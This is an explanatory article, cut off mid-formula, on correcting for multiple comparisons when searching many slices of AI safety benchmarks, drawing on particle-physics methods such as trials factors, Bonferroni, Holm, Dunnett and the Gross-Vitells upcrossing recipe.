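# The look-elsewhere effect in AI evaluation: correcting for a search over many benchmark slices

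## Why a gap found by searching many slices is weaker evidence than it looks

The look-elsewhere effect is a statistical problem that arises when someone searches many places for something unusual and reports the most unusual result. With enough places, chance alone will produce a striking result in one of them, so such a result is weaker evidence than the same result in a place chosen beforehand. The name comes from particle physics, where the places are the possible masses of an undiscovered particle. Statisticians call the general problem multiple comparisons. It also affects AI evaluation, because evaluators usually examine scores on slices of a benchmark as well as the overall score.

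An evaluator scores a language model's answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of items such as questions or requests. A slice is a subset of items that share a property, such as language, topic or length. Crossing two properties gives a grid of smaller slices called cells, such as privacy requests in French. A gap is the difference between a model's score on a slice and either another model's score on that slice or a reference, such as the model's own score in English.

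Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a real grid of this kind. Government AI safety institutes and related offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two models in ten languages on five kinds of harm, which makes up to 50 cells. The results they highlight include a difference between the models of up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, and a "surprising" weakness in English, where privacy safeguards scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other. To judge results like these, a reader needs to know how often a grid with no real differences would produce similar ones.

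### A grid with 120 cells

In a somewhat larger example with invented numbers, an evaluator writes 50 harmful prompts in each of 12 categories, such as fraud, weapons and privacy, and translates each into 10 languages. That makes 120 cells of 50 prompts. Models A and B respond to all 6,000 prompts, and a model passes a prompt if it declines to help. The evaluator searches the 120 gaps between the models and finds the most striking one in Korean fraud prompts, where A passes 45 of 50 and B passes 34, a gap of 22 percentage points.

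Fifty requests are a small sample of what a fraudster might ask in Korean, so two equally safe models will rarely score exactly the same on them. Statisticians therefore start from a null hypothesis, which for this cell is that the two models are equally likely to fail on such requests and any gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

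On 35 of the requests in this cell, the models either both passed or both failed, so those requests do not help to tell them apart. On the other 15, called discordant pairs, only one model passed: A on 13 and B on 2. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. Fifteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, of which 105 have exactly 13 heads, 15 have 14 and one has 15. The p-value counts splits at least this uneven in favour of either model, so it is 2 × 121 / 32,768 = 0.0074, or about 1 in 135.

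Many fields count a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and the Korean fraud cell's p-value of 0.0074 is well below that. Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, warns against the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.0074 does not mean that this probability is 0.74%, because the probability also depends on how plausible a difference between the models was before the test.

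### Local and global p-values

The calculation above gives the local p-value, which is the right number if the evaluator chose the Korean fraud cell before seeing any results, perhaps because customers had reported Korean scams. But the evaluator in the example picked the cell because it stood out from 119 others. The evaluator therefore needs the global p-value, which is the chance of finding a result at least as extreme in any of the 120 cells if none of them has a real gap.

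Suppose for now that the cells are independent and that each has exactly a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 when there is no real gap. Then, on average, 120 × 0.05 = 6 cells will have p-values below 0.05. The chance that none do is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.002, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.8%. An evaluator will therefore almost always find a "significant" cell, even if the two models are equally safe in every category and language.

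By the same reasoning, the Korean fraud cell has a global p-value of 1 − (1 − 0.0074)¹²⁰ = 0.59, so a grid with no real differences would contain at least one cell this extreme about 59% of the time. The ratio of the global p-value to the local one is called the trials factor, and here it is about 80.

| Local p-value of the most extreme cell | Cells expected at or below it by chance | Global p-value | Trials factor |
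|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.998 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 113 |
| 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 119 |

The trials factor approaches 120, the number of cells, as the local p-value shrinks. Two very rare results are unlikely to turn up in the same grid, so the chances for the separate cells can be added together. Multiplying the local p-value by the number of tests, as Bonferroni's correction does, therefore comes close to the exact answer. In a cell of 50 items with 15 discordant pairs, even a split of 14 to 1 would leave a global p-value of 0.11, and only a split of 15 to 0 would bring it under 0.05.

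Both assumptions are too simple. Pass counts are whole numbers, so in a small cell the true chance of a p-value below 0.05 is usually less than 5%. The cells are also not independent, because the same 50 fraud requests appear in all ten languages, and a request that model B fails in Korean may well be one it fails in Japanese. This kind of dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it clusters them, so more grids have none and some have a whole row of them.

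With these tools, the Kiswahili result from the government exercise looks stronger than the English privacy result. Three of the five harm categories had 100 prompts each and the others had more. Vij and colleagues do not give the number of discordant pairs, but if the models disagreed on 45 of 100 Kiswahili prompts, split 38 to 7, the local p-value would be about 3 in a million, and a search of 50 cells could not plausibly account for the result. For the English privacy result, if the 8% means percentage points, the gap is a net 12 of 148 prompts, and a split of 21 to 9 among 30 discordant pairs would give a local p-value of 0.043. The reference was also the best of nine other languages, which gave nine opportunities for a chance gap, even before counting the other four categories. The second model showed the same weakness, which adds some support, though it had answered the same prompts.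 The results came from a single run, and Vij and colleagues call them indicative.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that technical reports usually present several models at once, and that comparing K models in pairs takes K(K − 1)/2 tests. Ten models make 45 pairs, which gives 5,400 comparisons on the 120-cell grid. Of these, 270 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

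Some gaps survive a correction for the number of tests. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation on 190 behaviours, an exploratory result for one model in Spanish survived an adjustment for twelve tests, although the main comparisons failed a standard adjustment. Other gaps are weak before any correction. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, found that the false alarm rate was 8 points higher for items of unidentified language than for English ones. That gap came from 2 errors in 12 items against 4 in 46, and was not significant even as a single test.

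### Bumps, GAME and five sigma

Particle physicists met this problem on a large scale in the 1960s. Many particles decay too quickly to leave a track, so physicists inferred their existence from what they decayed into. They calculated the combined mass of the outgoing particles in thousands of collisions, plotted the results as a histogram, and looked for a bump where events piled up, without knowing beforehand at what mass it should appear.

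They measured the height of a bump in sigma, the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A three-sigma bump rises above the expected background by three times that amount. If chance fluctuations follow the bell curve, each number of sigma corresponds to a p-value, so the result of any test can be stated in sigma. The conversion is Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Z is the number of sigma and Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Two sigma corresponds to a p-value of 0.023, three sigma to about 1 in 740, four sigma to 1 in 32,000 and five sigma to 1 in 3.5 million. The Korean fraud cell's local p-value of 0.0074 corresponds to 2.4 sigma.

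Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many bumps chance would produce. Physicists around the world were calculating some 35 million mass combinations a year and plotting them in roughly 15,000 histograms, typically with 2,500 combinations in each. Each histogram had about 40 bins, and a bump could be one or more bins wide, so Rosenfeld conservatively allowed at least 10 deceptive fluctuations per histogram. That gives 150,000, which the paper rounds down to "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". At that rate, chance produces several four-sigma bumps and hundreds of three-sigma bumps every year. The number of published claims for exotic particles agreed reasonably well with the expected number of flukes.

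Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch had written a computer program, GAME, that made the same point. When a physicist brought in a four-sigma peak, the program fitted a smooth curve to the data as if there were no peak, generated 100 fake histograms from the curve and hid the real one among them. Other physicists then picked the most surprising histogram, and it was often a fake. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) retells a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about the program's first use, in which the experimenter chose two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the rest, including his own histogram. GAME was in effect a rough test of global significance. If the real histogram differs from the fakes only by chance, it has a 1 in 101 chance of being the most striking.

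Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects" and experimenters to publish smaller bumps but treat them as a reason to repeat the experiment. Grosso and colleagues calculate that, with 100,000 potential bumps a year, a five-sigma fluke would occur about once in 35 years. The advice became a convention, and Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less. By then, physicists also used the threshold to guard against errors in modelling the detector and to require more evidence for implausible claims. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) describes the threshold's original purpose as a fairly crude allowance for many trials, and criticizes some physicists for now applying it on top of an exact one.

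An evaluator has little reason to borrow the five-sigma threshold. In a cell of 50 requests, a five-sigma result would take at least 23 discordant pairs, even if all of them favoured the same model, and hence a gap of at least 46 points. The trials factor is more useful, and physicists have since learned to calculate it for each search. When the ATLAS collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, the bump had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. Over the full range of masses in the search, 110 to 600 GeV, the global significance was 5.1 sigma, which implies a trials factor of about 100. Cowan notes that a narrower range of 110 to 150 GeV would have given 5.3 sigma, which implies a factor nearer 30. The bump was the same, but the trials factor depended on how much of the range was counted as searched. An evaluator who tried five prompt formats and reported only one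 would therefore have the wrong trials factor, however careful the arithmetic.

### From masses to languages

The factor of 100 for the Higgs boson depends on how many effectively separate places the mass range contains. Counting every mass wouldn't work, because a continuous range has infinitely many. Tests of two very close masses also use nearly the same collisions, so testing both adds little to the search. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) shows how to estimate the effective number from a few simulations, by counting how often the test result rises above a low threshold as the scan moves along the range.

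Languages, unlike masses, don't lie on a continuous scale. There is nothing halfway between Korean and Swahili, and reordering the list doesn't change the evidence. This makes the evaluator's job easier in one respect, because the 120 cells can be counted. But a plain count treats the ten translations of one request as ten unrelated tests, whereas the physicists' method accounts for that kind of overlap. Some choices in an evaluation, such as the prompt length at which "long" begins, can also be adjusted almost as smoothly as a mass. It is therefore unclear how much of the physics correction applies to benchmark slices, and what an evaluator should use where it doesn't.

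## Corrections for a fixed list of slices

When an evaluator can list every slice before seeing any results, as with the 120 cells, correcting for the search requires little more than the local p-values and the number of slices. Statisticians call the full set of comparisons the family, and the probability of at least one false finding in it the family-wise error rate. To keep that rate at 5%, the evaluator has to test each slice at a stricter level than 5%.

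### Bonferroni and Šidák

Suppose the evaluator tests K slices and reports any with a local p-value of t or less. A slice with no real gap has a chance of at most t of producing a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ t + t + … + t = Kt.

Setting Kt equal to 0.05 gives Bonferroni's threshold, t = 0.05/K. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply the smallest local p-value by K to get an upper limit on the global p-value. This limit holds however the slices are related. No tighter limit is possible without further information, because if the false alarms never coincide, the probability of at least one is exactly Kt.

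Šidák's formula, which gave the global p-values in the previous section, assumes that the tests are independent. The probability of no false alarm is then 1 − t for each slice and (1 − t)ᴷ for all K, so the global p-value is 1 − (1 − t)ᴷ. For a cell among 120 with a local p-value of 0.001, Bonferroni gives a global p-value of 0.12 and Šidák gives 0.113. For the Korean fraud cell, whose local p-value is 0.0074, they give 0.89 and 0.59. The two corrections differ much only when the result is far from significant. At a family-wise rate of 5%, their thresholds for 120 cells are 0.000417 and 0.000427, so the choice between them will change few conclusions.

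A two-sided p-value of 0.00042 puts half of that probability in each tail of the bell curve, so the gap has to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero in either direction. (Physicists put the whole p-value in one tail and would call this 3.3 sigma.) A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the gap, about 8 percentage points with 50 prompts and 15 discordant pairs. The search therefore raises the gap needed for significance from roughly 15 points to 27. Further comparisons raise the threshold much less than the first ones. Comparing ten models involves 5,400 comparisons, 45 times as many, but raises the threshold only from 3.5 to 4.4 standard errors. An evaluator who is unsure whether some slices belong in the family can usually include them without raising the threshold much.

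Šidák's formula is safe in many cases where the tests are not independent. *On Probabilities of Rectangles in Multivariate Student Distributions* (Šidák, 1971) states that when test statistics are jointly normal, the chance that all of them stay within their two-sided limits is at least as high as if they were independent, whatever their correlations. One-sided tests have the same protection if no correlation is negative. With negative correlations, the formula can understate the error rate. For example, if an evaluator tests one cell both for "A is safer" and for "B is safer", each at 0.05, the two false alarms cannot occur together, so the chance of getting one is 0.10, slightly above the 0.0975 that Šidák's formula gives. Bonferroni's limit still holds, which is why Grosso and colleagues recommend Šidák only when there is good reason to think the tests are independent.

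Bonferroni thresholds don't have to be equal. They can be any set that adds up to 0.05, provided the evaluator fixes it in advance. If customers had already reported Korean scams, the evaluator could have given the Korean fraud cell a threshold of 0.01 and divided the remaining 0.04 equally among the other 119 cells. The p-value of 0.0074 would then have been significant, but the threshold for each of the other cells would have dropped from 0.00042 to 0.00034.

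### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's threshold allows for the possibility that none of the K gaps is real. Once the evaluator has good evidence that some gaps are real, fewer slices could produce a false alarm. Holm (1979) turned this into a step-by-step rule in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1), the third with 0.05/(K − 2), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports only the slices before it.

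In this invented case, an evaluator compares two models on five harm categories:

| Category | Local p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Fraud | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Weapons | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Hate speech | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Medical advice | 0.040 | 0.0500 | 0.060 | 0.200 |

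Only the privacy gap is significant under Bonferroni, while three gaps are significant under Holm. Medical advice is not one of the three, even though its p-value of 0.040 is below its threshold of 0.0500, because the Holm procedure had already stopped at hate speech. Holm's adjusted p-values apply the same rule. The smallest p-value is multiplied by 5, the next by 4 and so on, and any result smaller than the one before it is replaced by that earlier value.

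This procedure keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. To see why, suppose m of the K gaps are not real, and consider the first of these that the procedure wrongly reports. Every slice reported before it has a real gap, and there are at most K − m of those, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/m. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m slices to have a p-value of 0.05/m or less, and by Bonferroni's argument the probability of that is at most 5%. The proof holds for any number of real gaps and any dependence between tests.

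Holm's procedure never reports fewer gaps than Bonferroni's. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it "uniformly better" and suggest that researchers neglected it because its original form did not give adjusted p-values. But its advantage depends on how many gaps are real. On the 120-cell grid, the most extreme cell has the same threshold, 0.000417, under both methods. One finding relaxes the next threshold to 0.000420, and the threshold doubles only after 60 findings.

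Two analyses of language models show both situations. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. They were the last three in the sorted list, so this figure is three times a local p-value of about 0.022, which would have counted as significant on its own. Bonferroni would have multiplied that local p-value by 36, giving 0.78. Chandrahas had only overall scores, and a test that paired the models' answers question by question might find more of the gaps significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compares six small models on 1,497 questions from a harder version of the test. Five of the 15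 gaps had local p-values below 0.05, and the same three remained significant under either correction.

A different approach, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, and so permits more of them.

### How correlation lowers the cost of a search

If the results on two slices tend to rise and fall together, testing both is less likely to produce a false alarm than testing two unrelated slices. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* includes a simulation of four equally good models, which make six pairs. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The simulated tests did so only 19% of the time, because the gap between models A and B and the gap between A and C both depend on A's score.

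The effect is easiest to calculate when every pair of test statistics has the same correlation ρ, which must not be negative. Each statistic can then be written as the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

Zᵢ = √ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ,

where F and all the Eᵢ are independent bell-curve variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each Zᵢ also has a standard deviation of 1, because ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two have correlation ρ, because they have only F in common. If F takes the value f, then Zᵢ stays below a threshold c whenever Eᵢ is below (c − √ρ f)/√(1 − ρ). The Eᵢ are independent, so the probability that all K statistics stay below c is Φ of that number, raised to the power K. Averaging over the possible values of f gives the one-factor formula:

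P(largest Zᵢ ≤ c) = ∫ φ(f) · [Φ((c − √ρ f)/√(1 − ρ))]ᴷ df,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of f. The global p-value is 1 minus this probability.

Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, derive the formula and note its two limits. At ρ = 0, the shared part disappears and the formula reduces to Šidák's, Φ(c)ᴷ. As ρ approaches 1, the K statistics become copies of one another, so the formula approaches Φ(c) and the global p-value approaches the local one. The trials factor therefore lies between 1 and roughly K, depending on the correlation.

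Bonferroni's threshold ignores the correlation and so becomes stricter than intended. Das and Bhandari simulated 10,000 equally correlated tests, and Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, did the same for smaller numbers. In each case they applied one-sided Bonferroni thresholds meant to give a family-wise error rate of 5%. The actual rates were:

| Correlation | 100 tests | 500 tests | 10,000 tests |
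|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

For any fixed positive correlation, the rate falls towards zero as the number of tests grows, though Dey adds that getting close to zero takes something like 100 million tests. At the size of an evaluation grid the waste is moderate, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is negligible. The result also requires every pair of tests to be correlated. On the 120-cell grid, cells from different categories share no prompts, so the saving there is likely to be smaller.

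### Nine languages compared with English

An evaluator often compares a model's score in each of several languages with its score in English. The gaps are correlated even if the scores are not, because an English score that is low by chance makes all the other languages look better.

Suppose all ten scores have the same variance v and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the gap between a language and English is v + v − 2rv = 2v(1 − r). The covariance between two such gaps is rv − rv − rv + v = v(1 − r), where the last v comes from the English score they share. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 1/2 between the gaps. Because r cancels out, the correlation is the same whether the evaluator wrote new prompts for each language or translated one set, provided the translations are all equally correlated.

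Dunnett (1955) solved this problem in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* for experiments such as drug trials, in which several treatments share one control group. For nine treatments and large samples, the published table gives a one-sided 5% threshold of 2.42 standard errors. The one-factor formula with K = 9, ρ = 1/2 and c = 2.42 gives a matching global p-value of 0.050. Bonferroni's threshold for nine one-sided tests is 2.54. If each gap has a standard error of 4 percentage points, a language has to differ from English by 9.7 points under Dunnett's method and 10.2 under Bonferroni's. A single planned test requires only 6.6 points, so allowing for the correlation removes only a small part of the increase in the threshold caused by the search.

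Dunnett's threshold suits the surprising English privacy result from the government exercise because the reported gap was the largest by which any of nine other languages beat English. For paired answers, the number of standard errors is approximately the difference between the two counts of discordant pairs, divided by the square root of their total. For the first model, the hypothetical split of 21 to 9 used earlier gives 12/√30 = 2.2 standard errors, which is below Dunnett's threshold of 2.42, so its result probably would not pass. The second model's gap was about 21 of the 148 prompts, if the published figure means percentage points. That gap would pass if the model's English and best-language answers disagreed on no more than 75 prompts. If the family includes all five harm categories, it has 45 gaps and a Bonferroni threshold of 3.06, and the limit drops to 47 disagreements.

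The correlation changes if the evaluator collects more data in English than in the other languages. It falls to 1/3 if each language has separate prompts and English has twice as many as each of the others. Dunnett found that the most efficient design gives the control nearly √K times as many observations as each treatment. For nine languages, that means about three times as many prompts in English as in each of the others.

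### The effective number of tests

The saving from correlation can also be stated as an effective number of tests, the number of independent tests that would need the same threshold. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on…*, obtain it by solving Šidák's formula for K:

effective number = ln(1 − global p-value) / ln(1 − local p-value).

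In the language example, 2.42 standard errors correspond to a one-sided local p-value of 0.0078, so the effective number is ln(0.95)/ln(0.9922), or about 6.6. The nine comparisons with English cost about as much as 6.6 independent ones. But the number is different at other thresholds:

| Threshold in standard errors | Local p-value | Global p-value for nine gaps | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
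| 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| 2.42 | 0.0078 | 0.05 | 6.6 |
| 3.00 | 0.00135 | 0.01 | 7.4 |

The first row comes from the one-factor formula, and the last two use thresholds from Dunnett's tables. The effective number rises as the threshold gets stricter because extreme results coincide less often than mild ones. When two gaps have a correlation of 1/2 and one exceeds 1.64 standard errors by chance, the other also does 24% of the time, compared with 6% at 3.00 standard errors. As false alarms coincide less often, the tests behave more like independent ones, and at very strict thresholds the effective number approaches 9.

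Estimating the effective number of tests at one threshold and using it at another is therefore a mistake. An evaluator who found 5.2 effective tests at the uncorrected 5% level and put that into Šidák's formula would get a threshold of 2.33 standard errors and a family-wise error rate of 6.1% instead of 5%.

Geneticists, who may test hundreds of thousands of DNA markers at once, have several shortcuts for estimating the effective number of tests from the correlations alone, whatever the threshold. Halle and colleagues tried five of them on 1,000 neighbouring markers from a study of psychiatric patients. A direct numerical calculation gave 702 effective tests at a family-wise error rate of 5%, while the five estimates ranged from 397 to 994. Correcting for only 397 tests would have produced an error rate of 8.3%. An evaluator who has only summary scores is safer with Holm's procedure, which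 needs no estimate of the correlations. One who has the results for every item can account for the correlations by resampling.

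## The correction for a continuous search parameter

The Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm corrections all use K, the number of tests. A search over a continuous range of masses has no such number, so physicists instead count how often the test statistic rises above a set threshold as the mass varies.

### A parameter with no meaning under the null hypothesis

To test for a particle at one fixed mass, physicists fit two models to the data. One contains only background, and the other adds a bump of adjustable height at that mass. The likelihood of a model is the probability of the observed data under it, and the test statistic q is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the bump model's likelihood to the background model's. By Wilks' theorem, if there is no particle and the data are plentiful, q is distributed approximately like the square of a standard normal variable. The square root of q is the local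 significance, so q = 9 means three sigma.

If the mass is unknown, the fit can adjust that too. Wilks' theorem also covers models with two adjustable parameters, but only if the best-fitting value of each approaches a true value as data accumulate. Without a particle, the bump has zero height, so moving it to another mass changes nothing and there is no true mass to approach. The best-fitting mass is wherever the largest fluctuation is. Statisticians call the mass a nuisance parameter present only under the alternative hypothesis.

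Ignoring the search can cause many false alarms. Grosso and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Robert Davies, a regression in which the relationship between two variables changes at an unknown point. Treating the best-fitting point as known in advance raised the test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 20.8%.

### Davies' bound

Davies published a solution in 1977 and extended it to likelihood ratios in 1987. The solution treats q(m), the test statistic for a bump at mass m, as a curve over the whole range of masses. If there is no particle, the curve is random, and another set of collisions would produce a curve with peaks in other places. Physicists report the highest point, whose height is c, so the global p-value is the probability that a random curve rises above c anywhere in the range.

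A curve that exceeds c either starts above c at the lowest mass, or starts at or below c and rises through it at a higher mass. The point where it rises through c is an upcrossing, which *Testing One Hypothesis Multiple Times* (2018) defines as a point where the curve is at or below c just before and at or above c just after.

The probability of starting above c is the local p-value, because the lowest mass is a single point fixed in advance. The probability of at least one upcrossing is no more than the expected number of upcrossings, because a curve with one upcrossing adds one to the count and a curve with several adds more. Together these give Davies' bound:

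global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected number of upcrossings of c.

The bound is loose when c is low, and can exceed 1, because a typical curve crosses c several times. It becomes nearly exact when c is high, because most curves never reach c and hardly any cross it twice.

Raising the level for q from c₀ to c multiplies the expected number of upcrossings by e^(−(c − c₀)/2), whatever the shape of the bump or the background. To see why, let Z(m) be the significance in sigma at mass m, positive for an excess and negative for a deficit, so that q = Z². For Z to rise through a level u within a short step, it must start below u by less than the distance it climbs in that step. The chance of being that close is proportional to the height of the bell curve at u, and hence to e^(−u²/2). The steepness of the climb doesn't depend on u, because the slope of Z at any point is independent of its value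 there. A level of u for Z corresponds to u² for q, which gives the factor above.

### The Gross-Vitells recipe

Gross and Vitells used this scaling to estimate the global p-value from a small number of simulations. Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016), in *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, set out the counting as an algorithm. The whole recipe has five steps:

1. Fit the background model to the data and simulate a dataset from it, with no signal.
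2. Calculate q at closely spaced masses across the range.
3. Count how many times q is below a low level c₀ at one mass and at or above it at the next.
4. Repeat this for about 100 simulated datasets and average the counts.
5. Multiply the average by e^(−(c − c₀)/2), where c is the highest value of q in the real data, and add the local p-value.

Gross and Vitells tested the method on a simulated search for a bell-shaped bump on a smooth background, with masses from 0 to 120. At c₀ = 0.5, 100 simulated datasets had an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 upcrossings each. If the highest point is at three sigma (c = 9), the expected number of upcrossings is 4.34 × e^(−4.25) = 0.062. Adding the local p-value of 0.0027 gives a global p-value of at most 0.065. Treating the mass as an ordinary second parameter in Wilks' theorem would have given 0.011, about a sixth of that bound.

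Simulations are much more informative at the low level than at the high one, because nearly every simulated dataset has several upcrossings of 0.5, while only about one in 47,000 would contain a five-sigma peak. Gross and Vitells checked the extrapolation against about a million simulated datasets and found excellent agreement at high levels. In a similar test at 3.2 sigma, Grosso and colleagues obtained a trials factor of 52 from the recipe and 50 by counting high peaks in 300,000 simulated datasets.

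Rougher versions of the correction need no simulation. Davies estimated the expected number of upcrossings from the total distance the observed curve rises and falls. *Look-elsewhere effect* (2023), a worked example in code, counts upcrossings in the observed data alone. Its data are pure background with a chance peak of 2.45 sigma. The correction, based on five upcrossings, reduces this to a global significance of 0.66 sigma, with an uncertainty of 0.35. A check with 10,000 simulated experiments gave 0.73 sigma. Averaging the count over 100 simulations would make the uncertainty about ten times smaller.

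### Why the trials factor grows with significance

Extending the count in the Gross-Vitells example down to c = 0 gives 5.58, which they interpret as the effective number of independent regions in the range. Each region is a stretch of masses within which the fit can still move the bump to the best place, so it offers more chances for a high peak than a single test would. The trials factor is therefore well above 5.58. For high peaks it is approximately

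trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × (number of regions) × Z,

where Z is the local significance. The table compares this approximation with the factor from Davies' bound:

| Local significance | Local p-value | Expected upcrossings | Trials factor from the bound | Trials factor from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.0027 | 0.062 | 24 | 22 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000063 | 0.0019 | 31 | 29 |
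| 5 sigma | 0.00000057 | 0.000021 | 37 | 36 |

These local p-values are two-sided because Gross and Vitells count deficits as well as excesses. Counting only excesses would halve both the local p-values and the expected upcrossings, so the trials factor would not change.

The factor grows with the level c because the stretches of the range where the curve lies above c become narrower. The local p-value equals the average share of the range that these stretches cover, and the number of upcrossings is essentially the number of stretches. At a higher level, only the tips of the peaks lie above c, and the average width of a stretch shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/Z. A given share of the range therefore consists of more stretches, each of which is a separate opportunity for a false alarm.

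Bonferroni's multiplier, by contrast, is the number of tests at every significance. For independent tests, the exact trials factor rises with significance only until it reaches that number, as it did with the 120 cells. For a continuous range, it grows without limit, but slowly compared with the fall in the local p-value. Between three and five sigma, the trials factor grows by about half, while the local p-value shrinks by a factor of about 4,700.

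### The width of the bump

The number of upcrossings depends on both the length of the mass range and the width of the template, which is the shape of the bump that a real particle would produce after blurring by the detector. The fit compares the data with this template at each mass. A wide template covers collisions from a wide band of masses, so moving it slightly changes the result little, and the curve varies slowly instead of having the many separate peaks that a narrow template produces.

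The distance over which the test statistic becomes nearly independent of its earlier value is the correlation length. For a bell-shaped template of width ω, Grosso and colleagues give the correlation between tests at masses m and m′ as exp(−(m′ − m)²/4ω²). It falls to 0.37 at a distance of 2ω and to 0.02 at 4ω. When the template is much narrower than the range, this leads to

trials factor ≈ 1 + κ × (length of range / ω),

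where κ is 0.93 at three sigma, 1.2 at four and 1.5 at five. In their simulated search, the range was 10 and the width 0.2, so the factor is about 47 at three sigma and 75 at five. Halving the width would nearly double it, while a template as wide as the whole range would bring it close to 1.

Two physicists who search the same data over the same range may need different corrections if they assume different signal widths. The background fluctuations are the same in both searches, but a wider template is less sensitive to narrow ones. If the physicists don't know the width and scan over it too, the narrowest templates account for most of the correction.

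Both range and width affected the correction for the Higgs boson. *Observation of a new particle* (2012) reported p-values of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ locally (5.9 sigma) and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ globally (5.1 sigma), which give a trials factor of about 100 for the full mass range. The range of 110 to 150 GeV is a twelfth as long, but its trials factor is about a third as large. A likely reason is that detectors usually measure high masses less precisely, so the upper part of the full range contains fewer distinguishable masses per GeV.

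The correction matters more for a weaker excess. In *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), which used only the 2011 data, ATLAS found a local excess of 2.9 sigma near 126 GeV. Its global p-value was about 15%, or roughly one sigma, which means that chance alone would produce an equally large excess in about one search out of seven. The particle later turned out to be real.

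### Searches in two dimensions

A neutrino telescope may look for a source at an unknown position in the sky, so that q forms a surface over a map instead of a curve over a line. In *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search*, Vitells and Gross (2011) replace the count of upcrossings with the Euler characteristic of the area where the surface lies above c. This is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes in them. On a line there are no holes, and the number of pieces is the number of upcrossings, plus one if the curve starts above c, so the method reduces to Davies' bound. At high levels on a map, the area usually vanishes or consists of one small island, and the expected Euler characteristic is close to the probability of having an island at all. It has the form

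local p-value + e^(−c/2) × (N₁ + N₂√c),

where N₁ and N₂ depend on the search. Measuring the average Euler characteristic at two low levels is enough to find both.

Vitells and Gross applied this to part of the sky seen by IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole. From 20 simulated skies without a source, they found averages of 33.5 at c = 0 and 94.6 at c = 1, which gave N₁ = 33 and N₂ = 123. The formula agreed with about 200,000 simulated skies at small p-values. With these constants, the trials factor for a four-sigma spot is about 2,800, and roughly one sky in six would contain such a spot by chance. Because of the N₂ term, the factor grows with the square of the significance, faster than in one dimension.

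### A Bayesian route to the trials factor

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, derive a trials factor without simulations. A Bayesian who doesn't know the mass spreads the prior probability evenly over the range and averages the likelihood over it. If the data locate a bump to within a standard error of σₘ, the rest of the range fits poorly and lowers the average. Compared with the likelihood at the best-fitting mass, the average is smaller by a factor of

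N = (length of range) / (√(2π) × σₘ),

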